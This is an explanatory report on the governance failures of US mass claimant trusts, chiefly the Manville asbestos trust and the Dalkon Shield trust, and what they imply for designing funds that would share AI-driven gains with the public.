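# Governance failures of mass claimant trusts as a guide for AI benefit funds

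## How a mass claimant trust works and what an AI benefit fund would be

A mass claimant trust is a fund with its own trustees, set up to pay a very large group of people harmed by a company or an industry. Companies and courts in the United States have created dozens since the 1980s, mostly for people with diseases caused by asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral once common in insulation, roofing and brake linings. A fund's funder is the company, industry or state that provides its money or shares.

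In recent years politicians, researchers and AI companies have proposed related funds that would pass gains from artificial intelligence to a whole population. These AI benefit funds have almost no history, but mass claimant trusts have nearly forty years of it, much of it recorded in court files and audits. That history is relevant to four decisions that anyone designing an AI benefit fund will have to make: who controls the money, how to keep out false claims, how to make the money last, and who represents the people it should reach.

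### Why a court creates a trust

Asbestos diseases usually appear decades after exposure. Estimates of the number of Americans exposed range from 27 million to 100 million, according to *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. A company that sold asbestos insulation in 1960 could therefore face lawsuits in 1985, and more in 2010 from people who had felt well in 1985. If the company paid claims in the order they arrived, the earliest plaintiffs could use up all its money. Ordinary bankruptcy is a poor remedy because it deals with known creditors, and people who will fall ill in twenty years do not yet know they will have a claim.

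The first asbestos trust, the Manville Trust, was set up in the late 1980s, and Congress wrote the arrangement into bankruptcy law in 1994 as section 524(g) of Title 11 of the U.S. Code. A company facing asbestos suits files for reorganization, which halts all suits against it while it continues to operate. It then negotiates a plan with its creditors under which a new trust takes over its asbestos liabilities and some of its assets, typically cash, insurance rights and shares. The court then issues a channeling injunction, which sends all asbestos claims against the company to the trust and bars suits against the company itself. Victims can still sue other companies that remain solvent.

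The law attaches conditions to the injunction. The trust's funding must include the company's own securities and an obligation to make future payments. The trust must also own a majority of the voting shares of the company, its parent or a subsidiary, or have the right to own such a majority if specified events occur. At least 75 percent of the present claimants who vote must approve the plan. People who are not yet ill have no vote, so the court must appoint someone to protect their rights. The court must also find reasonable assurance that the trust can pay present and future claims "in substantially the same manner". In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected the plan of Plant Insulation Co., a seller of asbestos insulation, because it did not comply with the law.

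By 2011, GAO had counted 60 such trusts with about $37 billion in assets. From 1988 through 2010, they had paid roughly $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims. Because one worker can claim from several trusts, the number of people behind those claims is smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

### One claim, from filing to payment

Suppose a retired pipefitter who worked in shipyards has mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, chest or abdomen that typically kills within a year or two of diagnosis. His lawyer works out which bankrupt companies' products were in those shipyards and files a claim with each company's trust. Each trust has its own trust distribution procedures, the written rules on who qualifies, for how much and in what order. *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts* (2010), by Lloyd Dixon, Geoffrey McGovern and Amy Coombe of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, describes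 how these rules usually work. A coalition of asbestos defendants and insurers helped fund the study.

The pipefitter needs medical records that support the diagnosis and a doctor's statement that at least ten years passed between his first exposure and his illness. He also needs evidence that he worked with or near the particular company's asbestos. Social Security records, invoices or a coworker's sworn testimony may be enough. He then chooses a method of review. Expedited review leads to a fixed sum called the scheduled value, which is the full amount the rules assign to a type of claim before any reduction. Individual review takes account of his age, his dependents and what plaintiffs in similar cases have won in court, and may bring him more or less than the fixed sum. Only 2 to 3 percent of claims go through individual review.

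The trust places the claim in a queue by filing date. A reviewer, often at an outside processing company, checks it against the criteria and sends it back if something is missing. If it passes, the trust makes the pipefitter an offer and asks him to sign a release. He can refuse and go to arbitration, and after that he can sue the trust, though very few people do.

This process is cheap because it involves no opposing lawyer. In 2008, about 95 percent of the largest trusts' spending went to claimants (before their own lawyers' fees), compared with RAND's figure of 69 percent for asbestos lawsuits through 2002. The comparison somewhat overstates the trusts' advantage because it leaves out the cost of negotiating each trust during the bankruptcy. Without an opposing lawyer, the process also lacks the person with the strongest motive to catch a false claim.

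The offer is usually much less than the scheduled value. Most trusts cannot pay in full and still have money for people who fall ill later, so they apply a payment percentage, the share of a claim's assigned value that the trust pays. If the scheduled value is $100,000 and the payment percentage is 25 percent, the pipefitter receives $25,000. If his lawyer takes a typical fee of a quarter of that, he keeps $18,750.

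The percentage matters because it leaves money for later claimants. For example, a trust with $100 million that expects 4,000 claims of $100,000 each faces $400 million in claims. Before investment income and running costs, it can pay everyone 25 cents on the dollar. If it paid in full, the first 1,000 claimants would take all the money and the other 3,000 would get nothing.

Now suppose the forecast was wrong and 8,000 people eventually file. After 2,000 payments of $25,000, the trust has $50 million left and 6,000 claims still to come, with a face value of $600 million. It can pay those people about 8 percent, or roughly $8,300 each. Had the trustees known the true number at the start, they could have paid everyone $12,500. The bad forecast alone, without any theft, moved money from later claimants to earlier ones.

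The median payment percentage among the large trusts in RAND's study was 25 percent, and the range ran from 1.1 percent to 100 percent. Many trusts also cap total payments each year, so late claimants may have to wait until the next year. They also set a claim payment ratio, which reserves most of each year's money for the most serious illnesses. At the ten trusts that published the breakdown, claims for noncancerous conditions made up 86 percent of the claims paid in 2007 and 2008 but received 37 percent of the money.

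Trustees manage all this, but they need the consent of two parties to change the payment percentage. The trust advisory committee represents present claimants, and usually consists of lawyers from the firms with the most clients among them. The future claimants' representative, appointed by the court, represents people who do not yet know they will have a claim. The two have opposed interests by design, because the pipefitter wants a high percentage now and a woman who will fall ill in fifteen years wants a low one. The claimants themselves "cannot directly control the trustees", as RAND put it, and no one else controls them closely either. GAO found that once a plan is in force, neither the courts nor the Justice Department's bankruptcy officials have any specific duty to oversee how the trust runs, although the trusts generally file annual financial reports with the court.

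An asbestos trust is an open claims fund, which pays anyone whose claim meets its criteria. Its trustees cannot know at the outset how many people will file. A closed list fund pays only for people or items already on a fixed list, so its total cost is far easier to predict. The main danger is instead that the list leaves out someone who should be on it.

### Four kinds of failure

Capture is control of a fund's decisions by a group whose interests differ from those of the people the fund should pay. Committee membership is only preliminary evidence of capture, since a law firm with seats on many advisory committees may simply have many sick clients. A decision that cost beneficiaries money and profited the people who made it is much stronger evidence, especially if nobody outside the group could have stopped it. The obvious places to look are fees and loose eligibility tests that bring a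 law firm more paying clients.

A claim is fraudulent if it rests on false statements about illness, exposure, loss or identity. Court findings and confessions are the best evidence of fraud, followed by independent re-examination of a sample of claims. Claiming from several trusts does not prove fraud, because a shipyard worker may well have handled the products of a dozen manufacturers. But a man who tells a trust that he handled its company's insulation every day, and tells a jury that he never saw it, has lied to one of them.

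Clean audits are some evidence that trusts pay valid claims, but weaker evidence than they first appear. GAO interviewed officials from trusts that had conducted audits, and none reported finding fraud. One trust had sent a sample of X-rays to an independent doctor, which does test the diagnoses. But each trust checked claims against its own criteria and generally did not compare a claimant's account of his exposure with what he had told other trusts, so a claimant who gave them contradictory work histories would have passed.

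A fund is depleted when it can no longer pay later beneficiaries on the same terms as earlier ones. The clearest sign is a cut in the payment percentage, and other signs are a freeze on payments or a loan to cover them. A low percentage alone is not depletion. A trust that pays every claimant 10 percent was underfunded from the start, which is the funder's failure and possibly the court's, but it has treated its claimants alike.

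Poor representation is the hardest of the four failures to document, because the people it harms often do not know that they are beneficiaries. A group is poorly represented when no one has both a duty to it and the power to refuse a bad deal on its behalf. Useful evidence includes who chose and paid the representative, whether that person ever objected to anything, and whether the group with the least influence got the worst terms. One failure can also cause another. Lawyers who control a fund may keep its tests loose, which lets in bad claims that use up money belonging to people who have not yet filed.

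### What an AI benefit fund would be

An AI benefit fund is any fund, public or private, that is meant to pass gains from AI to a whole population. Its beneficiaries need not show any injury. The Public Wealth Fund that OpenAI proposed in 2026 would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It would resemble a closed list fund whose list is all citizens. A fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI would be an open claims fund, and someone would have to decide whether each applicant lost the job because of AI or an ordinary recession.

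One of three ways to fill such a fund is with company shares. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in 2026 would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and deposit that stock in a public fund, according to his Senate office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Although this is legally a tax, the fund would hold shares, so its value would rise and fall with the fortunes of those companies. Its managers would also have a reason to want the companies to prosper even when the public might want to restrain them.

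An AI benefit fund could also receive a share of company profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The obligation rises in brackets, like an income tax, but the brackets are set as percentages of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world product, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world product, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

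In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion), for a total of about $488 billion. A company that earned $200 billion that year would owe nothing, so a fund that relied on it would have no money.

The third way is a tax in money, which a government collects and pays into the fund. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo has proposed a 10 percent surcharge on what AI companies charge for tokens, the small units of text used to measure usage, with the proceeds kept in a lockbox for displaced workers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists this among several similar ideas. But the fund would have to compete with other uses for tax revenue. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*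 (2026) gives both redistribution and paying for regulators as reasons to tax AI, and money spent on one is not available for the other.

O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that taxation might be better overall than their Windfall Clause. They argued that a voluntary commitment could send money across borders and needs only the consent of individual companies, whereas a tax needs a political majority. They listed aims for the body that would distribute the money, including accountability and legitimacy, but left its design to later work.

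### Why compare them, and with which cases

The older trusts are most useful as a guide to distributing money. Both kinds of fund serve huge groups of people who each have a small stake and no practical way to supervise the trustees. If trustees waste $10 million that belongs to 200,000 claimants, each claimant loses $50. If an AI benefit fund for 300 million people loses $1 billion, each person loses a little over $3, which is too little for anyone to hire a lawyer or read the accounts. An unhappy shareholder can sell, but a trust claimant cannot take his claim elsewhere once an injunction bars him from suing, and a citizen cannot exchange her share of a national fund for a share in a better one. The future claimants of a trust correspond to people not yet born when an AI benefit fund starts to pay.

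The funds useful for testing this comparison have extensive public records and differ in where their money came from or who controlled it. Three of them each match one of the three ways of financing an AI benefit fund. California's Fire Victim Trust received half its funding in shares of the utility whose equipment had started the fires. James Hardie, an Australian building-products company, pays a share of its cash flow into a fund for its asbestos victims. The US Black Lung Disability Trust Fund is financed by a tax on coal.

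The asbestos trusts are the main test of control by claimants' lawyers. The trust for users of fen-phen, a diet-drug combination, bears on the cost of checking claims, and the tobacco and opioid settlements on what happens when governments receive money on other people's behalf. These cases are poor evidence of how often such funds go wrong, because funds mostly become well documented when somebody sues or investigates. The report includes the Dalkon Shield trust, which paid women injured by a contraceptive device, because its money lasted. Without at least one such fund, nobody could tell whether a feature shared by all the failures had caused them or is simply found in all such funds.

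## The Manville and Dalkon Shield trusts: one ran out of money and one did not

The Manville Trust, which pays people made ill by one company's asbestos, opened in November 1988. The Dalkon Shield Claimants Trust, which paid women injured by a contraceptive device, opened about a year later. Each had funding worth somewhat more than $2 billion and faced around 200,000 claims within a few years. The Manville Trust stopped paying almost everyone after twenty months. The Dalkon Shield trust paid its claimants and shared out the surplus.

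### A budget for 100,000 claims

Johns-Manville was the world's largest asbestos manufacturer when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It faced more than 16,500 lawsuits, and over 400 new ones arrived each month. Forecasts of how many people would eventually claim ranged from 50,000 to 200,000, according to *Resolving Asbestos Claims* (1990) by Marianna Smith, who was the trust's executive director. By December 1986, when the bankruptcy court approved a plan, the planners had narrowed the range to 83,000 to 100,000 claims over the trust's life, which would last into the middle of this century. They expected an average claim to cost $25,000, rising by 4 percent a year.

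These estimates appear in *In Re Joint E. & S. Dist. Asbestos Litigation* (1995), the U.S. District Court opinion in which Judges Jack Weinstein and Burton Lifland approved the trust's eventual rescue. At the upper estimate, 100,000 claims at $25,000 each would cost $2.5 billion. Manville would pay in a little more than that over 26 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), so the plan had little room for error.

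Most of the money would also come late. The trust started with $869 million in cash, insurance proceeds and sums owed to it, along with 80 percent of Manville's shares and two bonds with a face value of $1.8 billion. The bonds would pay $75 million a year from August 1991 to 2014. From 1992 the trust could also take up to a fifth of Manville's annual profits. The planners knew the numbers were uncertain, but they believed the trust could pay every claim in full if claims stayed within the estimates and arrived at about the same pace as the money.

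### Twice the cost in sixteen months

The Manville trust had received more than 97,000 claims by the end of August 1989, nine months after it opened. By the end of March 1990 it had received over 140,000, or over 150,000 according to Weinstein's earlier memorandum, *Findley v. Blinken* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court, 1990). The trust settled 14,000 claims during 1989, at an average of more than $40,000 each.

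With growth of 4 percent a year, the planners' $25,000 per claim would have reached about $28,000 by 1989, and 100,000 claims at that price would have cost $2.8 billion. Instead, 140,000 claims at $40,000 cost $5.6 billion, twice as much. The 40,000 extra claims, at the expected price, account for $1.1 billion of the difference, and paying $12,000 more than expected on all 140,000 accounts for the other $1.7 billion. Even if there had been only the expected 100,000 claims, the higher price would have left the trust $1.2 billion short, and thousands more claims were still arriving.

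Smith argued that the early claimants were unusually expensive. Many were acutely ill, and some had worked in Manville's own plants, so no other company shared the liability. They had also waited between six and twelve years while medical costs rose. This is plausible, but it may not fully explain the size of the payments. Marvin Frankel, a lawyer the court appointed as special master to examine the trust's finances, noted that it was paying on average more than twice what Manville had paid before the bankruptcy, and that it had offered "nothing resembling a complete explanation". Part of the reason may be that the trustees owed a duty to the claimants they were negotiating with, and so did not bargain as hard as a company defending a lawsuit would. Frankel left the question for later, and nobody accused the trustees of misconduct.

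### Paying in full, in order of filing

The plan required the trust to process claims in the order people had filed them and to pay each one in full. It also required the trust to preserve assets for people who had not yet filed, but, as Smith complained, it gave the trustees no way to hold money back for them. In its first year the trust paid over $600 million to people who had sued before the bankruptcy, about 70 percent of its initial assets other than shares and bonds.

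With $2.5 billion in assets and $5.6 billion in claims, the trust could not have paid everyone in full under any rule. But paying in full on a first-come basis puts the entire loss on whoever comes last. At $40,000 each, $2.5 billion covers 62,500 people and leaves the other 77,500 with nothing, while equal shares would give all 140,000 about $17,900. Full payment also hides the problem, because the trust can keep paying until the money is nearly gone. In early 1990 the trust announced that it would pay 40 percent of each settlement at once and the rest over five years. According to Smith, the trust had already tried hard to warn judges and claimants' lawyers about the shortfall, but only this announcement made the problem widely known.

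The right to sue made matters worse. A claimant could sue the trust if it had not processed the claim within 120 days, a rule meant to prevent delay. A staff of about a hundred could not value tens of thousands of claims in that time, so many claimants gained the right to sue. They had good reason to use it, because the trust could take a claim with a trial date out of the queue and settle it early. The trust often did so to save the cost of a defense, according to *Findley v. Fagen (In re Findley)* (Newman, 1993), an appeals judge's ruling in the same litigation. A claimant who sued could therefore overtake people who had filed earlier and waited.

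Starting 240 days after the plan took effect, other asbestos companies could also bring the trust into lawsuits against them to try to make it share the cost, and they did so in tens of thousands of cases. The trust could therefore have to pay for a defense even when the sick worker had never sued it. By the spring of 1990 it was a party to more than 90,000 cases and was due to take part in hundreds of trials a month.

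The trust paid outside defense lawyers $13.7 million in 1989 and more than $40 million in part of 1990. This spending was heading for more than $52 million a year, over two-thirds of the $75 million the bonds would bring in annually. Claimants' own lawyers also took fees out of the trust's payments. The trust's general counsel told Frankel, on anecdotal evidence, that these fees came to between a third and a half of the payments. Frankel invited the claimants' lawyers to supply accurate figures, but they declined, calling the subject irrelevant to his inquiry.

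Legal costs were a small part of the Manville trust's shortfall. At $52 million a year, they would total about half a billion dollars over ten years, while the trust's liabilities exceeded its assets by more than $4 billion.

### The freeze of 1990

In July and August 1990 Weinstein and Lifland ordered the trust to stop paying claimants, except those who could prove urgent medical need or extreme hardship. At the end of September it had $26 million available for $76 million of bills due by the following March. Frankel reported in November that the trust was "deeply insolvent". He put its assets at between $2.1 billion and $2.7 billion, against $6.5 billion in pending and future claims and another $448.5 million already owed on settlements and court judgments.

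His total allowed for only 47,000 future claims. That was the trust's own estimate, made by forecasters who had just seen the original estimate fail badly. Four years later the trust's consultants expected more than 300,000.

### Why the appeal court rejected the first rescue

Lawyers for the claimants, the trust, Manville and some of the other companies negotiated a rescue that autumn. Manville agreed to pay up to $520 million more over seven years. To change the payment rules, the negotiators used a class action, a suit that a few people bring on behalf of a whole group. On November 19, 1990, five plaintiffs sued the trustees on behalf of all beneficiaries, none of whom could opt out, and filed a proposed settlement the same day.

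The settlement divided sick claimants into two levels. Level One, which would be paid first, included people with cancer or severe asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) and the families of those who had died. They would receive up to 45 percent of the value of their claims. People with milder conditions were in Level Two and would wait until the third year. Weinstein and Lifland estimated that Manville's shares would have to reach $24 or $25 before the trust could pay Level Two the same 45 percent. The shares had been trading between $4 and $5.

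The two judges approved the settlement in 1991, and objectors appealed. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, threw it out in *In Re Joint Eastern and Southern District Asbestos Litigation* (1992), mainly because the same people had consented on behalf of groups with conflicting interests. For example, under the original rules, a man with mild scarring who filed in 1988 could expect full payment before the money ran out. Under the settlement, he would wait two years for 45 percent at most, and probably less, so that sicker people and later filers could have more. None of the five plaintiffs was assigned to represent only people like him.

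The Second Circuit held that each such group needed a representative with "undivided loyalties" to it. For this settlement, that meant four separate representatives for the early and later filers in Level One and Level Two. The co-defendants needed their own because the settlement barred them from offering juries evidence that Manville shared the blame. So did MacArthur, a distributor of Manville products, because the co-defendants argued in other lawsuits that it should bear Manville's share. The court also held that bankruptcy law did not allow judges to rewrite a plan already in force, so any new deal would have to rest on ordinary trust law and properly given consent.

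The claimants' lawyers asked the court to reconsider the split between early and late filers, and in 1993 it reversed itself on that point. Newman, who had also written the 1992 opinion, admitted that the court had misread the filing queue. The plan set the order in which the trust would process claims, which only roughly determined the order of payment. Nothing in the record suggested that early filers had bargained for protection in case the money ran out. The trust did not arrange claimants in a queue until April 1989, more than two years after they had voted on the plan. The court kept its other requirements for separate representatives.

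This change probably made a rescue possible, because a representative who spoke only for early filers would have had little reason to accept partial payment instead of full payment.

### Ten cents on the dollar

The parties returned to negotiation with separate representatives for co-defendants, distributors, MacArthur, present claimants, future claimants and people who already had settlements or judgments. They reached a deal in July 1994, and Weinstein and Lifland approved it in January 1995. The deal dropped the two levels and gave everyone with a new or unsettled claim the same payment percentage, initially 10 percent.

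Scheduled values ran from $12,000 for scarring of the lining of both lungs to $200,000 for mesothelioma. The trust paid 10 percent of these values, or $1,200 and $20,000. Claimants could sue only after arbitration. If a jury awarded more than the maximum for the disease, the excess would come from a second pool of money, which the judges doubted would ever exist. Co-defendants could no longer bring the trust into court to defend itself, but they gained the right to have Manville's share of the blame counted without further proof.

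Separate representation seems to have changed the terms, most clearly for the co-defendants. It also took time, and most claimants waited more than four years for payments to resume. Equal percentages took away the priority that the sickest people would have had under the first settlement, and some objectors complained that they deserved a larger share.

People who had settled or won judgments before November 19, 1990 did far better than anyone else. About 11,300 of them accepted roughly 70 percent of what the trust owed them and received a total of $343 million in 1994. A man with a $50,000 settlement from October 1990 would have received about $35,000, while a man with the same illness who settled for $50,000 in 1995 would have received $5,000.

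The trustees had to review the percentage at least every three years. If they raised it, the trust would top up everyone it had already paid, but nobody would have to give money back if they lowered it. This is sensible, since few sick people could repay a trust, though it leaves later claimants to bear the whole of every cut.

The trust projected its finances to 2049 with and without the settlement.

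| | With the settlement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims paid, 1988–2049 | 503,921 | 71,641 |
| Claims left unpaid | 0 | 432,280 |
| Total paid | $4.99 billion | $2.62 billion |
| Share of claim value paid | 10%, then 13.6% from 1998 | 100% until the money ran out |
| Year the money runs out | 2049 | 2000 |
| Operating cost per claim, 1995–2000 | $164 | $2,321 |
| Arbitration and litigation costs, 1995–2000 | $7 million | $212 million |

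Both columns assume the same claims. The Manville trust had settled 29,407 claims by the end of 1992, had 171,725 waiting, and expected 302,789 more. At an average of $42,820 each, the total came to $21.6 billion. In 1986 the planners had budgeted for $2.5 billion. The new forecast had about five times as many claims as the 1986 plan, each worth about 1.7 times as much.

Some of the other assumptions favored the settlement. The trust assumed it would sell its Manville shares for $12.71 each with the settlement and $7 without it, and that it would earn 8.89 percent on its investments after the sale instead of 5.5 percent. The U.S. District Court thought the high share price might be too optimistic and the low one too pessimistic, and asked for a projection using $10 in both cases. This cut the settlement's advantage in total payments from $2.4 billion to $1.4 billion. The number of people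 paid hardly changed. The trust would still pay 503,921 claims with the settlement and 83,618 without it, and most of that difference comes from paying each person about a tenth of the claim's value.

Cheaper processing mattered less than one would expect from the cost per claim. Of the original $2.4 billion advantage, the trust attributed $1.4 billion to investment income, $800 million to the higher value of its shares, and only $200 million to lower expenses. Much of the investment income would come from holding the money longer, in effect at the expense of claimants, who had to wait for it.

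### Too low again

Under the new rules, the trust paid claims much faster than forecast. By August 2002 it had paid over $2.9 billion to about 500,000 claimants, according to Austern (2002), who testified to the US Senate on its behalf. The 1995 forecast was 503,921 paid claims by 2049, and the trust had almost reached that number 47 years early. It had about $1.8 billion left. The payment percentage was supposed to rise to 13.6 percent but had fallen to 5 percent. Someone with mesothelioma and a scheduled value of $200,000 now received $10,000, half of what the trust had paid at first.

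The judges had known that the forecast was uncertain. A court-appointed panel of experts had considered anything from 176,000 to 619,000 claims plausible for 1993 to 2049, and the settlement provided for regular reviews for that reason. But the errors were systematic. One of the claimants' leading lawyers told the judges that earlier projections "have always been too low" (quoted in Weinstein and Lifland, 2002, *In Re Joint East. & South. Dist. Asbestos Litig*). Much of the new wave of claims came from people with non-cancerous conditions, many of whom had no noticeable symptoms. The trust's own audit of X-rays is the best-known evidence on whether they were all ill. In 2002 the trust and the representatives of present and future claimants rewrote the disease categories, the scheduled values and the rules on evidence, and the judges approved the changes.

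This depletion was much milder than the one in 1990. Later claimants' share was halved, whereas under the original plan it would have fallen from full payment to nothing. The trust also survived. As of 2026 it has paid over $5 billion to more than one million claimants, according to Motley Rice's *Johns Manville & Asbestos*. Motley Rice is a claimants' law firm whose members hold an advisory position at the trust, so it has an interest in describing the trust as a going concern. By the firm's figures, the trust settled 78,673 claims for about $285 million from 2020 to 2024, or roughly $3,600 each, including 13,572 claims for $49.5 million in 2024.

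The new total also shows that the expert panel's forecast was far too low. More than a million claimants have now received money, and at most about 200,000 of them filed before 1993. At least 800,000 therefore filed later, well above the panel's highest plausible figure, with more than two decades still to go.

The early payments still distort the totals. By September 1994 the trust had paid $1.07 billion to about 29,000 claimants, roughly $37,000 each. They make up about 3 percent of everyone it has ever paid, but they received about a fifth of the money. The comparison is a little unfair, since the first claimants included many of the sickest and had waited longest. Even so, if the trust had paid the first 15,700 claimants only 10 percent of the $679 million they received before the class action began, it would have kept about $610 million. At the average payment of about $3,900 between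 1994 and 2002, that would have covered more than 150,000 further claims, even without investment income.

### The Dalkon Shield trust

A.H. Robins, a Virginia drug company, sold the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine device, in the United States from 1971 to 1974. The device's string could draw bacteria into the womb. Users suffered pelvic infections, miscarriages and infertility, and some died. Robins filed for bankruptcy in August 1985. The court set a claims deadline of April 30, 1986, and more than 300,000 claims arrived after a publicity campaign in the United States and abroad. The court then required each claimant to complete a short questionnaire, and about 200,000 claims remained.

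Judge Robert Merhige next had to decide what those claims were worth in total. Experts surveyed a sample of the women and examined their medical records, but Robins's side still argued for around $1 billion and the women's side for $4 billion or more. In December 1987 Merhige set the total at $2.475 billion. American Home Products, a larger drug company that bought Robins, provided most of the money. The figure was a cap, so if the claims turned out to be worth more, the women could not recover the difference from the companies.

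The Dalkon Shield trust gave claimants three simple options. A woman with few or no medical records could sign a statement and receive $725. A woman who could document her use of the device and a listed injury could choose a fixed payment of up to $5,500. A woman with a more serious injury could submit full medical records and receive an individual offer. The trust did not negotiate its offers, so a lawyer gained little by holding out for more. Anyone who refused an offer could go to arbitration or to a jury, but only after the trust had reviewed her claim and held a settlement conference with her.

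Tens of thousands of women took the small fixed payments, and the claims cost less than Merhige had allowed for. The trust paid the surplus to claimants, and the court limited lawyers' fees on these extra payments to 10 percent. The trust closed around 2000.

### Would a filing deadline have saved Manville?

The obvious explanation for the difference is that the Dalkon Shield trust had a closed list of claimants, while the Manville trust stayed open to new claims. The Dalkon Shield had been off the American market for more than a decade when the deadline for claims passed, so most of the injured women already knew they were hurt. In Manville's case, people were still falling ill from asbestos they had inhaled in the 1950s.

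Manville's 1990 accounts can be used to test this explanation. So that nobody could accuse Frankel of exaggerating the insolvency, the claimants' lawyers gave him a calculation that was as favorable to the trust as they could make it. They assumed no further claims, valued each of the 129,254 unsettled claims at $22,951, ignored all future running costs, and used the highest value they could find for every asset. The claims still came to $2.97 billion and the assets to $2.88 billion, so the trust was insolvent even before paying any of the $434 million it already owed in settlements.

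A deadline in 1990 would therefore not have saved a trust that paid in full, but it would have shown what the trust could afford. The trust estimated its claims on file and unpaid settlements at $5.2 billion and its assets at no more than $2.35 billion, enough to pay everyone about 45 cents on the dollar. Although a known list of claims cannot make up for inadequate funding, it makes the right payment percentage much easier to choose.

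Even with a fixed list of claimants, experts' estimates of what the same women's Dalkon Shield claims were worth differed by a factor of four or more. At Manville's average of around $42,000, the 200,000 Dalkon Shield claims would have cost about $8.4 billion, more than three times the cap. The trust stayed solvent partly because it kept control of how much it paid per claim. Manville lost that control to the courts, where settlements rose as trial dates approached. The Dalkon Shield trust also allowed jury trials, so the right to sue probably did not ruin Manville by itself. Manville's mistake was to let claimants sue after 120 days, whether or not the trust had made them an offer.

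The Manville trust could not have set a fair deadline for claims. The expert panel's preferred forecast was that about 23,700 men would file mesothelioma claims between 1993 and 2049. A 1990 deadline would have shut them out before they became ill. A fund for workers displaced by AI would face the same problem, since many of them would still have their jobs when the deadline passed.

The Dalkon Shield surplus is also less of a success than it sounds, because it means the trust could have afforded higher offers from the start. Women who accepted $725 in the first years had to decide before anyone knew there would be money left over.

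## Who controls the asbestos trusts

Congress modeled section 524(g) on the Manville Trust and on a second trust that UNR Industries, another asbestos company, had set up copying it. The law came shortly before a wave of asbestos bankruptcies. GAO reported that the United States had 16 asbestos trusts holding $4.2 billion in 2000, and 60 holding almost nine times as much by 2011. RAND found that the newer trusts had nearly identical rules and governing structures, and suggested this may be because the same small group of claimants' lawyers, defense firms and insurers' lawyers kept negotiating them.

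### The vote before the trust exists

Claimants' lawyers gain their influence during the bankruptcy. The company's plan needs the approval of at least 75 percent of the present claimants who vote, and the claims of those who approve must make up at least two-thirds of the value of all claims voted. According to RAND, the company in practice wins this vote by gaining the support of lawyers who represent enough claimants. If 100,000 people vote, firms representing just over 25,000 of them can block the plan and the protection from future suits that it would give the company. In return for their support, the firms can bargain over the amount of money, the tests that claims must meet and the seats on the trust advisory committee.

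Each claimant's vote counts equally toward the 75 percent needed to approve a plan, however ill the claimant is. If the voters in a bankruptcy had roughly the same mix of illnesses as the claims that trusts paid in 2007 and 2008, 86 percent of them would have noncancerous conditions, but their claims would make up only 37 percent of the value. They could meet the 75 percent requirement by themselves, but neither they nor the cancer patients could reach the required two-thirds of the value alone. Each group could therefore block a plan, which may help explain why trusts still pay so many claims for milder conditions.

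Some companies tried to arrange who would vote on their bankruptcy plans. In a prepackaged bankruptcy, a company negotiates the plan before it files, which can cut the time in court from nearly four years to a few months. Fuller-Austin, the first asbestos company to use this method, took 70 days. Combustion Engineering, a boiler maker, paid many claimants most of what it owed them before filing and left each with a small "stub claim" that still carried a vote. They had little reason to care how the trust would treat everyone else. In 2004 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order approving the plan.

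Future claimants have no vote. RAND reported in 2010 that the company's insurers and the other companies that claimants were suing usually had no say either. But in 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Truck Insurance Exchange v. Kaiser Gypsum* that an insurer responsible for paying the claims may object to a plan.

A company can also use delay against claimants, because nobody can sue it while it is in bankruptcy. Bestwall, a subsidiary that holds asbestos liabilities from Georgia-Pacific products, had been in bankruptcy for eight and a half years by February 2026. That month a group of people with mesothelioma asked the court to put a trustee in charge, complaining that Bestwall had "expressed zero interest" in a plan that would pay them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bestwall Asbestos Claimants Move to Appoint Bankruptcy Trustee* (2026). Most of the people who had mesothelioma when the case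 began have probably died without payment from Bestwall.

### 255 posts and 122 people

RAND looked up who held the main posts at the 26 largest active trusts. It counted trustees, advisory committee members, future claimants' representatives and the lawyers who advise each of them. In total, 122 people from 83 organizations held 255 posts. Nine organizations had people in posts at more than five trusts. The lists of legal advisers were incomplete, so the true overlap may have been greater.

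| Organization | Role | Trusts (of 26) | Share of the trusts' 2008 assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazan, McClain, Abrams, Lyons, Greenwood and Harley | Advisory committee | 15 | 64% |
| Weitz and Luxenberg | Advisory committee | 11 | 74% |
| Cooney and Conway | Advisory committee | 11 | 73% |
| Baron and Budd | Advisory committee | 11 | 63% |
| Motley Rice | Advisory committee | 8 | 52% |
| Goldberg Persky White | Advisory committee | 6 | 57% |
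| Bergman Draper and Frockt | Advisory committee | 6 | 30% |
| Caplin and Drysdale | Lawyers for the committees | 6 | 57% |
| Campbell and Levine | Lawyers for the trusts | 6 | 44% |

The percentages overlap because several firms sit on the same committees. Weitz and Luxenberg, for example, sat on the committees of trusts holding about $13 billion of the $18 billion total, but it shared those committees with other firms and had to deal with the trustees and the future claimants' representative.

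RAND took money from asbestos defendants and insurers for this study, and it started from data it bought from Bates White, a consulting firm whose economists have worked with asbestos defendants. But the counts are hard to slant, because the underlying documents are public and 23 of the 26 trusts checked the data about themselves. GAO did its own work at the request of the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, but took its payment totals for the years before 2009 from RAND.

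RAND's count is now sixteen years old, but more recent evidence suggests that the same names still recur. Motley Rice still has its advisory position at the Manville trust. James Patton, a Delaware bankruptcy lawyer, was serving as future claimants' representative at six trusts when a company nominated him for another in 2019.

### What the committee and the future claimants' representative can block

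Trustees run an asbestos trust from day to day. They invest its money, hire its staff and pursue the company's insurers for payment. Many earn $500 an hour, or an annual fee of $60,000 to $75,000 plus hourly pay for meetings and travel. Under some trust agreements, the advisory committee and the future claimants' representative set the trustees' pay.

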